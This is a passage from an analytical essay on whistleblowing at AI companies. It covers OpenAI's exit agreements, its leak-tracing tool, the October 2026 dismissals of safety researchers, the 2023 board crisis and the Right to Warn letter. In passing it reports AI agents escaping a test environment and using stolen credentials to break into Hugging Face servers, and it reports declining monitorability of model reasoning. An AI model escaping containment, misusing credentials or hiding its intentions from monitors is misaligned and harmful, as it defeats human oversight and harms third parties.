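Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in the spring of 2024 and refused to sign. He risked losing about $2 million in vested equity, which AIWI says was 85% of his family's net worth.

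OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's first article. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then reported that Altman had signed 2023 corporate papers that gave the company the power to cancel units, although people often sign such papers without reading every clause. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed the agreement, and released them from non-disparagement unless the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, but he could not have known he would when he refused to sign.

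AIWI also notes that only five former employees are publicly confirmed as released. OpenAI may have released others too, since most of those who received its message had no particular reason to announce it.

In another dispute, in July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures and published its whistleblowing policy that October.

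The threat of losing equity could have kept former employees quiet even if, as OpenAI says, it never cancelled anyone's. The secrecy clause also made this effect impossible to measure from outside, because people who left with no complaints and people who had signed away the right to complain both said nothing.

The exit agreements, though, are a poor explanation for why employees bypassed the board. They made it expensive to criticise OpenAI in public, but a leaver who had signed could presumably still write privately to a director. If fear of losing equity had determined where people took their concerns, it should have pushed them towards the board. Kokotajlo instead risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to speak publicly.

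His stated reasons were not mainly about punishment either. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was not ready for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and that staff who tried to publish research on its risks met a "chilling effect". He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. A better hotline would not have resolved his complaint about what the company allowed its researchers to publish.

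### Tracing leaks

People who want to avoid the risk Kokotajlo took can talk to a reporter anonymously, but this has become harder to do safely. An anonymous disclosure from February 2026 in AIWI's collection concerns OpenAI's search for leakers. OpenAI's security team built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news articles containing leaks with that material and identify which employees had access to the leaked information.

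A search like this shows who could have leaked something, and it becomes more useful with every leak. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and three articles each draw on a different document that a tenth of them can open. After the first article, there are 500 suspects. If access to the three documents were unrelated, only about five people would be able to open all of them. In practice, members of a safety team tend to read the same things, so the list would be longer, but many of the people on it would be from that team.

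OpenAI has ordinary reasons to look for leakers, such as protecting trade secrets. But AIWI sees both the tool and the subpoenas OpenAI issued against nonprofit critics as systems built to deter future disclosures. The tool probably deters people whether or not OpenAI intended it to.

The same method could in principle help identify someone who uses OpenAI's Integrity Line. Even without metadata, the content of a report can narrow down who wrote it. AIWI does not allege that OpenAI has ever used the tool this way, but an employee deciding whether to trust the hotline might still worry about it.

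### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had recently helped investigate an embarrassing incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to audit the incident independently, with Korbak as the technical point of contact. METR published a detailed report in late August.

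There was also a dispute about monitorability, which is how well people can detect a model's dangerous intentions by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak had worked on why monitorability had fallen in OpenAI's Astra models, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving it. On September 1, *The Information*, a technology news site, published an article about security concerns over a technique behind Astra. The three researchers were evidently suspected of leaking the story, because they later denied doing so in writing.

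OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms, without saying what information the researchers allegedly mishandled or what each of them did with it. A spokesperson accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), and described a pattern of misconduct. On October 9 the company called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

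*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collects the researchers' individual statements, which were more specific. Korbak said the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI's head of safety said the company no longer trusted Korbak, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. In its answers to Fortune's questions, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

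Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues explain that she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox alongside her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

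Balesni says in his defence that he needed to talk to other organisations to do his job. According to the letter, he checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang wrote that any of her former colleagues who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups could be next. She also wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. OpenAI had also cited a leak when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written to the board about security, in 2024.

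Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to OpenAI's three safety oversight bodies. It refers to "every person on this email thread", so they seem to have emailed it to the recipients as well as posting it on October 8. Directors sit on the Safety and Security Committee, so the email would have reached part of the board directly rather than bypassing it.

The researchers had several reasons to publish the letter as well as send it. Rumours were circulating, including one about a shared "board-level memo", and they said nobody at the company had put that allegation to them. They also asked the recipients to share the letter widely inside OpenAI, which they could not easily do themselves without badges or company accounts. A public post would reach their former colleagues even if the recipients did nothing.

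Most of their requests concern the people still at OpenAI, and they do not ask for their jobs back. They ask the company to keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors, including Altman's September 12 commitment to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They also ask it to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, to reaffirm publicly that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set clear rules for working with external safety organisations.

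OpenAI answered the letter with a public post and an internal memo. The post, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), calls the investigation "thorough". Neither ABC News on October 9 nor EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) on October 23 mentions a reply from any of the three oversight bodies.

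More details emerged on October 22. According to EconoTimes's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but told the *Journal* that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which partly answers the researchers' first request.

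The public evidence doesn't show whether the dismissals were retaliation. Sending disappearing messages to an outsider could plausibly breach a company's information rules, and an employer would reasonably worry about what they contained. But OpenAI has not shown that the messages included anything sensitive. Wang's account of the email is easy to believe and easy to check, since IT departments normally keep records of such requests. Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may have enforced a real rule that it had previously let people ignore, and done so because it disliked what these three were doing.

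The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and the researchers say in the letter that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as the work went on. They argue that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, nobody at the company can tell what is allowed. This could frighten staff even if every dismissal was justified, because people who don't know the rules have to avoid anything that might turn out to be forbidden.

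It is unclear how much the dismissals have frightened people. The researchers had already left when they wrote that their former colleagues were afraid to speak, so they were probably relying on what friends told them. They also wrote that, until the week of the dismissals, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. If that is right, fear can't explain much about how OpenAI's safety researchers behaved in the months before October 2026, although it may explain more afterwards.

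### What the companies' promises leave uncovered

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns under their reporting policies, and SB 53 bans such retaliation against covered employees in California. The October dismissals suggest several ways a company could punish someone without clearly breaking any of these promises.

A company can dismiss an employee in retaliation and give another reason. Most OpenAI staff work at will, according to Transformer, which means that under American law the company can dismiss them without showing good cause. Dismissal for an illegal reason is still illegal, but the employee usually has to challenge it, and the company has most of the relevant documents. Safety researchers handle sensitive information every day, so someone looking for a breach of the information rules can often find one, whether or not it is the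 real reason for the dismissal.

The promises also depend on whom the employee told. SB 53's ban on retaliation does not cover reports to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such as METR. Korbak says he was doing his job when he talked to METR. He was not reporting a concern through any channel, so a promise to protect people who do may not have applied to him.

OpenAI's 2024 promise protects vested equity, but employees who lose their jobs normally stop earning more equity. Transformer cited the loss of lucrative future payouts as one reason OpenAI staff may not feel safe enough to speak. It also called the company's policy general and short on specific guarantees, and objected that reports went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company. That criticism predates the January 2026 revision, which gave Compliance a larger role.

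Legal protection may also come too late to repair the damage. AIWI describes how Lukasz Krupski faced surveillance and sanctions after reporting safety concerns at Tesla. He brought two legal cases and won both, but received about £10,000 in compensation and is still unemployed. An AI researcher who knows this story might reasonably conclude that winning in court would not make up for losing their career.

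Congress could strengthen the law by passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The bill was still a proposal when AIWI wrote about it in March 2026. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that the definition of risk would be crucial. A law that protects only reports of illegal conduct might do little for someone worried about a danger that no existing law addresses.

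### Why would a frightened employee go public?

Some people did behave as we would expect if they feared retaliation, by leaking anonymously or waiting until they had left. AIWI's 16 anonymous disclosures fit this pattern, as does the 2024 Right to Warn letter. In the letter, 13 people complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. Six of the seven publicly known signatories AIWI lists were former employees.

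These people took care to limit their exposure to retaliation, which suggests that fear affects when employees speak and whether they give their names. But this does not explain why they chose the public over the board, because an employee can also report anonymously inside the company, and a former employee can write to a director.

The simple model of reporting can be extended to this choice. Let *p₁* and *q₁* be the chances of success and of retaliation if the employee writes to the board, and *p₂* and *q₂* the same chances if the employee goes public. As before, *B* is the value of fixing the problem and *C* is the harm that retaliation would do. Going public is then the better choice if

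(*p₂* − *p₁*) × *B* > (*q₂* − *q₁*) × *C*

The left side is how much publicity raises the chance of fixing the problem, and the right side is the extra harm it is likely to bring. If fear is the only difference between the two routes, *p₂* equals *p₁* and the left side is zero. The employee should then go public only if that is safer than writing to the board.

The table shows how the answer changes with the employee's situation. The numbers are invented, with *B* set at 100.

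| Situation | Chance of retaliation, board | Chance of retaliation, public | Harm (*C*) | Extra chance of success needed to justify going public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current employee in a large team | 30% | 60% | 20 | More than 6 percentage points |
| Small team, where a report is easy to trace | 55% | 60% | 20 | More than 1 point |
| Former employee | 30% | 60% | 5 | More than 1.5 points |
| Publicity gives protection | 30% | 20% | 20 | None, even if success is slightly less likely |

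Fear alone can favour going public only in the last row. Employees who are on a small team or have already left have less to lose by going public, but they still need some other reason to prefer it.

Publicity could protect employees by making retaliation embarrassing. A manager can quietly sideline an employee who wrote a private memo, but if the employee is well known, reporters will ask what happened. In 2024, for example, OpenAI did not promise to leave vested equity alone until its exit agreements had become a public scandal. Acting in large numbers may also help, because a company would struggle to dismiss the 394 OpenAI employees who, according to Korbak and colleagues, signed the Pacing the Frontier petition.

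But publicity often fails to protect whistleblowers. Only one of AIWI's six named whistleblowers still works for the company where they raised concerns. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, published a critical book about the company. Its staff denounced the book, and the company, by then called Meta, enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting it. Transformer reports that at a public event in London, she mimed sealing her lips when the conversation approached the subject of Facebook.

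It also seems unlikely that many employees go public mainly for protection. They would have to expect retaliation anyway, and believe the company would be more worried about its reputation than angry about the disclosure. This makes most sense for someone who has already complained internally and noticed the consequences. That person would be responding to retaliation that had already begun, as the three researchers in October partly were when they wrote to answer rumours as well as to make recommendations.

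Reports from small teams are easier to trace, which probably matters more at AI companies than at most employers. When only a few specialists know about a problem, reporting it anonymously gives them little protection, so they may choose a route with more influence. OpenAI's leak-tracing tool strengthens this effect because it also makes anonymous tips to reporters less safe.

Even so, someone in that position could write to the directors under their own name. The risk of being traced explains why an employee would give up on anonymity, but it makes the board and the press similarly dangerous, so it doesn't explain why the employee would choose the press.

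The order in which people raise concerns is another reason to doubt that fear is the main explanation. A journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes in Transformer that they usually raise a concern informally several times first, and that almost all then try an official channel before they approach the media. Sources have an incentive to tell a reporter that they tried everything else. But if the pattern is real, these people risked being known as critics inside the company before they talked to an outsider. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid retaliation would have skipped that stage.

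Former employees provide the clearest test because the company cannot fire them, and since 2024 OpenAI has promised not to cancel their vested equity. They may still worry about their reputation or about confidentiality agreements, but those worries apply more strongly to a newspaper interview than to a private letter to a director. A former employee who goes only to the press therefore probably expects the board to do nothing, or wants something the board cannot provide. Korbak, Wang and Balesni no longer worked at OpenAI when they wrote their letter, and they both sent it to the directors and published it.

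## Do employees distrust boards because boards side with the chief executive?

An employee may expect nothing from the board because its directors seem too close to the chief executive to overrule him, but OpenAI's directors did overrule theirs in 2023. After senior staff told them that they could not trust Sam Altman, the board fired him on November 17. Five days later, OpenAI agreed to reinstate him and replace most of the directors who had voted to fire him.

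### How the complaints reached the directors

By that autumn the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They needed the vote of at least one insider for a majority.

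Sutskever gave them that vote after a long wait. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, for different reasons, and the balance changed.

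Sutskever discussed Altman with the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman.

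Sutskever confirmed the main points to a jury in May 2026. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had also talked "for a long time" about removing Altman.

This is unusually direct evidence that closeness between a board and its chief executive can hold back a complaint. Sutskever was on the board himself, yet he thought it would not act while Altman's friends were in the majority. But he responded by waiting and then taking his complaint to the directors he could rely on, rather than to a newspaper.

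Toner told The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that two executives had come forward, mostly in October 2023, with experiences they had not felt comfortable sharing before. She said they described "psychological abuse", saw no point in giving Altman feedback, and sent supporting screenshots. She did not name them, but press reports identified them as Sutskever and Murati.

Sutskever and Murati had both disputed parts of this story. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical online review of her claims, quotes Sutskever's lawyer as saying that the claim that Sutskever had approached the board was "categorically false". Murati said that directors had come to her for feedback and that she told them only what Altman had already heard.

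The sworn evidence is closer to Toner's version. She testified that Sutskever had reached out to confide his concerns, and that this was a starting point for the dismissal (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). It is unclear whether Murati or the directors approached the other first.

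Sutskever went directly to the independent directors instead of using a hotline or compliance office, but very few people could have done the same. He could approach the directors because he sat on the board with them, and most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, who ran much of the company. A junior researcher with the same worries would have had neither access to the directors nor the screenshots.

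### What the complaints were about

The directors already had their own doubts about Altman. Toner says he did not tell them in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, which they learned of on Twitter, or tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also says he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. McCauley testified that the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She added that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed.

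Altman has said that he "very significantly" disagrees with Toner's recollection, and that ChatGPT was a low-key release based on a model that had been available for about eight months. OpenAI says he had no personal financial interest in the fund. At the trial he called himself honest and trustworthy. The trial did not settle this dispute, because Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. The advisory jury found for OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* report that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

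If the directors were right, they needed the reports that Sutskever and Murati gave them. Toner called the chief executive the board's main source of information about the company. Directors in that position cannot learn from him whether he is misleading them, so reports from other insiders are very valuable.

However, the complaints were not mainly about safety, so the episode is limited evidence about safety reports. After leaving the board, Toner wrote that the directors had not acted out of a wish to slow OpenAI's work (Fortune, 2023). Part of Sutskever's memo did concern a safety review for the model GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyers argued at the trial that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. But Sutskever had heard this from Murati, and he conceded in his deposition that he did not know firsthand whether Altman had supported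 or opposed the review.

Other parts of the memo were weaker still. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, denies it and says the incubator only asked Altman to choose between two jobs. Sutskever did not check the story or speak to several people the memo named as witnesses, because it "didn't occur" to him. As far as he knew, the other directors had not discussed doing so either.

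### Why the staff sided with Altman

The directors told almost nobody except their lawyers before they acted. Toner says they were sure that Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. Most staff therefore learned of the dismissal with no warning and very little explanation beyond the board's statement that he had not been "consistently candid".

About 95% of OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless every director resigned. They wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and had never given written evidence for their allegations despite many requests.

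The board had 52 pages of written allegations, but could not easily have shown them to staff without exposing Sutskever and Murati as the source. Confidentiality protected them and allowed the directors to reach a vote, but it also meant that hardly anyone at the company had heard the board's case when it voted. Any board that acts on a confidential complaint about a popular chief executive will have this problem.

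Toner gives other reasons for the revolt. She says staff heard that the only choices were Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. She adds that some were about to make a lot of money by selling shares, many cared about their colleagues and their work, and others were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. The online review of her interview finds these motives plausible but reasonably objects that they don't show the staff were wrong about Altman.

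Sutskever's signature shows how hard the letter is to interpret. He signed within days of voting to dismiss Altman, and testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, a news report on the trial, describes him as still defending the decision to fire Altman while criticising the board for haste, inexperience and accepting poor legal advice. So at least one person signed for a reason other than confidence in Altman, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

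The directors also gave staff some reason to doubt them. Toner told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, and the signatories quoted the remark in their letter. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that she had said something like that. He also described a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

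### Who chose the new board, and what the review found

Altman helped choose the directors who would oversee him next. In text messages with Microsoft executives, quoted by GeekWire, he proposed a board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Under this proposal, Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. He asked whether Microsoft could accept this arrangement.

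The new board looks like a compromise in which both sides had a veto and Altman had more bargaining power, not simply a friendly board that he picked. One of its members, D'Angelo, had just voted to fire him, and in the same messages Altman called the deal "bullshit" that he would accept to save the company. Taylor and Summers say that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. Toner says the outcome was neither a board of Altman's choosing nor the end of OpenAI.

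The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened, and Taylor and Summers supervised the review. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents, held dozens of interviews, and found that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

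The summary partly supports the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had accurately described their reasons and had acted within their broad discretion. But it found that they had acted too quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That phrase leaves open whether his conduct justified removal.

OpenAI did not publish the full report. Toner and McCauley have criticised the company for giving few details and for withholding the findings even from employees. Companies often keep internal investigations private, so this does not prove that OpenAI had something to hide. Sutskever, who had more reason than most to be suspicious, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. Even so, an employee wondering whether Altman had misled the board in 2023 could not read the evidence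 and had to rely on a summary from directors who had decided to keep him.

### Did the channel work?

In one sense, reporting to the board worked about as well as any employee could hope. Two senior people told independent directors that the chief executive was dishonest. The directors asked for evidence, kept the complaint from him, and dismissed him within weeks, so it is hard to say they sided with him.

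The decision lasted five days, though, and three of the four directors who had voted against Altman (Sutskever, Toner and McCauley) left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. An employee might conclude that directors who act on a complaint can lose their seats over it, and that their successors will remember this.

These readings fit together if we separate a board's willingness to act from its power to make a decision stick. In the model used earlier for fear of retaliation, *p₁* was the chance that writing to the board would fix the problem. It can be split into two parts:

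*p₁* = *a* × *s*

The claim that boards side with the chief executive means that directors are unlikely to act on an employee's report. In 2023, the chance that directors would act turned out to be high, but the chance that their decision would survive was close to zero.

Suppose an employee thinks directors would act half the time, and that a decision against the chief executive would survive one time in five. The chance of success is then 10%. Replacing the directors with people who always acted would raise it to only 20%, while winning over enough of the staff that every decision survived would raise it to 50%.

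If that is roughly how OpenAI works, colleagues matter more than directors, and an open letter is one way to reach them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni hoped their letter would do this. But this explanation is an inference from one crisis, and no employee seems to have given it as a reason for going public. Current OpenAI employees could also reach colleagues with an internal post.

Dismissing a chief executive is also about the most drastic thing a board can do. Staff would be much less likely to revolt over a decision to delay a model by a month, so *s* is probably higher for most safety concerns than the events of 2023 suggest. The directors also made mistakes, and might have kept more of the staff on their side if they had checked Sutskever's evidence and prepared a proper explanation. Altman had no controlling block of votes like Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta, so his power that week depended on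 employees' and Microsoft's opinions of him, which could have been different.

### Who sits on the board and its safety committee

The board changed several times after Altman's return. The table shows its membership and how many of the four directors who dismissed him remained. Entries from October 2025 onward are for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit.

| Date | Directors | Voted to dismiss Altman |
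|---|---|---|
| Early November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | 4 of 6 |
| After Altman's return | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor | 1 of 3 |
| March 2024 | Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo, Summers, Taylor | 1 of 7 |
| June 2026 | Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman, Taylor | 1 of 8 |
| September 2026 | The same, plus Christiano, Vélez and Vince | 1 of 11, if nobody else has left |

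Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI announced the results of the review. Two months later the company created the Safety and Security Committee and put him on it. Roth's *OpenAI has a new safety team* describes him as leading it with two other directors, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. In that period, an employee who took a concern about Altman's decisions to the board's safety committee would have been raising it with a group that included Altman, a situation Sutskever had taken care to avoid in 2023.

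Altman later left the committee. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it, and Inside Philanthropy lists D'Angelo among its members. So D'Angelo, who received Sutskever's memo and voted to fire Altman because of what he had learned, helps oversee safety at OpenAI today.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the committee belongs to the Foundation but oversees safety across the whole company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it put every Foundation director except Kolter on the board of the business as well. Kolter attends that board's meetings without a vote, and OpenAI promised to move a second director to the same position within a year. The people who are supposed to hold the company to its mission, including Altman, are therefore largely the same people who sit on the business's board.

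Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, still regards the committee as an important safeguard that the nonprofit kept. It says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to stop a model's release, and that directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests in such decisions. The caution is fair, because outsiders will find this power hard to judge until the committee uses it against management's wishes.

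The newest appointments brought in both business and safety experience. In July 2026, ahead of a possible stock market listing, OpenAI added two chief executives to its board, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on AI standards for the US government. He joined the safety committee and, like Kolter, has no vote on the board of the business.

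Christiano shares many of the worries of the employees who have gone public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there is a meaningful risk of people losing control of AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

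A researcher with a serious concern therefore has better reasons to raise it with the safety committee now than in May 2024, provided Compliance passes it on.

### What the Right to Warn signatories asked for

Thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on June 4, 2024, about a week after OpenAI formed the committee with Altman on it. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including former OpenAI employees Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The six anonymous signers included all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

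*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" are not enough to change this. The letter names no company, but OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are the obvious examples of such structures. It does not accuse any director of loyalty to a chief executive. By its argument, a board could be wholly independent of management and still fail to provide effective oversight, because the company has to compete and raise money.

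They asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by taking away vested equity, a demand that followed the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements. It would offer a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with the right expertise. It would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could take their concerns to the public or any of those bodies as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

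The signatories accepted that employees with confidential information should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. Until then, they held that employees should remain free to take the information to the public. People who distrusted boards entirely would have had no reason to make this concession, or to list the board first among the recipients.

However, the process they described would deliver concerns to regulators and an outside organisation as well as the board, so directors who ignored a warning would know that others had seen it. The rule about trying other routes before going public also applied only to confidential information. An employee could publicly criticise the company's approach to risk in general terms from the start.

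OpenAI's Integrity Line did not meet the signatories' terms because it leads to company staff, so their decision to go public was consistent with their own rule. The decision shows that they found the existing routes inadequate, but it does not show that they had tried the board and found that Altman controlled it.

### Stated distrust and inferred distrust

Few employees have said explicitly that they distrust their company's board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for more powerful AI, came closest among non-executives. According to The Mendocino Voice, she testified in May 2026 that after Altman's return she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

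Her objection was to the directors' expertise, so it isn't evidence of whether they sided with the chief executive. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, so they presumably expected her evidence to help their case. She left after OpenAI decided to dissolve her team at the end of 2024 and she saw no other role there that would let her do the work she wanted. She did not give the board as her reason for leaving. OpenAI has since appointed Kolter and Christiano, which would at least partly address her objection.

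The strongest statement of distrust in OpenAI's directors is the staff letter of November 2023, whose signatories were angry that the board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most employees then would have trusted the board more if it had been closer to Altman. Safety researchers may have felt differently, but about 95% of employees signed, so many safety researchers must have signed too.

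William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 17, 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), he said he resigned because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". "They" refers to OpenAI as a whole, though a reader could easily infer distrust of the board. His prepared remarks do not mention the board, which appears only in the text of the Right to Warn letter he attached.

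Saunders's evidence was about the company's conduct. He said OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour, and that for long periods, gaps in its security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI systems cleverer than their supervisors, no longer existed, and its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. It is reasonable to think a vigilant board would have dealt with some of this, but Saunders did not say whether he or anyone else had told the directors.

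He also told the senators that the incentive to develop AI quickly applied to the entire industry. As remedies, he proposed legal protection and a clear point of contact for whistleblowers, third-party testing before and after a model's release, and an independent oversight organisation, but he did not ask for better directors.

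## Why did Frances Haugen take Facebook's documents outside the company?

Frances Haugen, like Saunders, asked legislators for outside oversight rather than better directors. She worked at Facebook, the social media company now called Meta, from 2019 to 2021 and left with tens of thousands of pages of its internal research. She had concluded that its leaders already knew about the harms described in the research and would not give up growth to reduce them. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, was chief executive and chairman and controlled most of the shareholder votes, so the other directors could not have overruled him for long even if they had agreed with her.

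### From Civic Integrity to the Senate

Haugen told 60 Minutes that she took the job at Facebook only on condition that she could work against misinformation, because she had lost a friend to online conspiracy theories. Facebook assigned her to Civic Integrity, which dealt with risks to elections, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower* (2021), the transcript of that broadcast. Her team handled misinformation wherever Facebook had no outside fact-checkers, which was most of the world.

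Facebook dissolved its Civic Integrity unit within weeks of the November 2020 US election. Haugen said this was when she stopped trusting the company to "invest what needs to be invested to keep Facebook from being dangerous". Facebook replied that it had moved the work to other units. It also said the election protections it still needed remained in place in February 2021, as MediaPost's *Facebook Calls Devastating '60 Minutes' Whistleblower Segment 'Misleading'* reports.

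After Facebook moved Civic Integrity's work elsewhere in the company, Haugen joined a group whose managers came mostly from Civic Integrity. She told senators that she and the other managers all left that group within the same six weeks. Some went to other teams and some left the company.

Haugen's last job at Facebook was in counterespionage. Sometime in 2021 she began secretly copying documents, and she wanted enough of them that nobody could question whether the findings were real. She left in May. In September the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on her documents, and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. She stayed anonymous until October 3, when she gave her name on 60 Minutes, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

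The *Journal* reported that false claims about COVID-19 vaccines had flourished on Facebook and that celebrities and politicians could escape penalties for a time, according to Michigan Public (2021). The documents also included a study in which 13.5% of teenage girls said Instagram, which Facebook owns, made thoughts of suicide worse. In another, staff estimated that Facebook acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech.

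### What she and her colleagues had already raised

Haugen's known complaints inside Facebook were about staffing. In the UK Parliament's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), the transcript of her evidence in London that October, she says she repeatedly warned that critical teams had too few people and was told that Facebook accomplished "unimaginable things with far fewer resources" than anyone would think possible. Her counterespionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about. She saw things there that worried her on national security grounds, but she had lost faith in her chain of command and did not know how else to escalate them.

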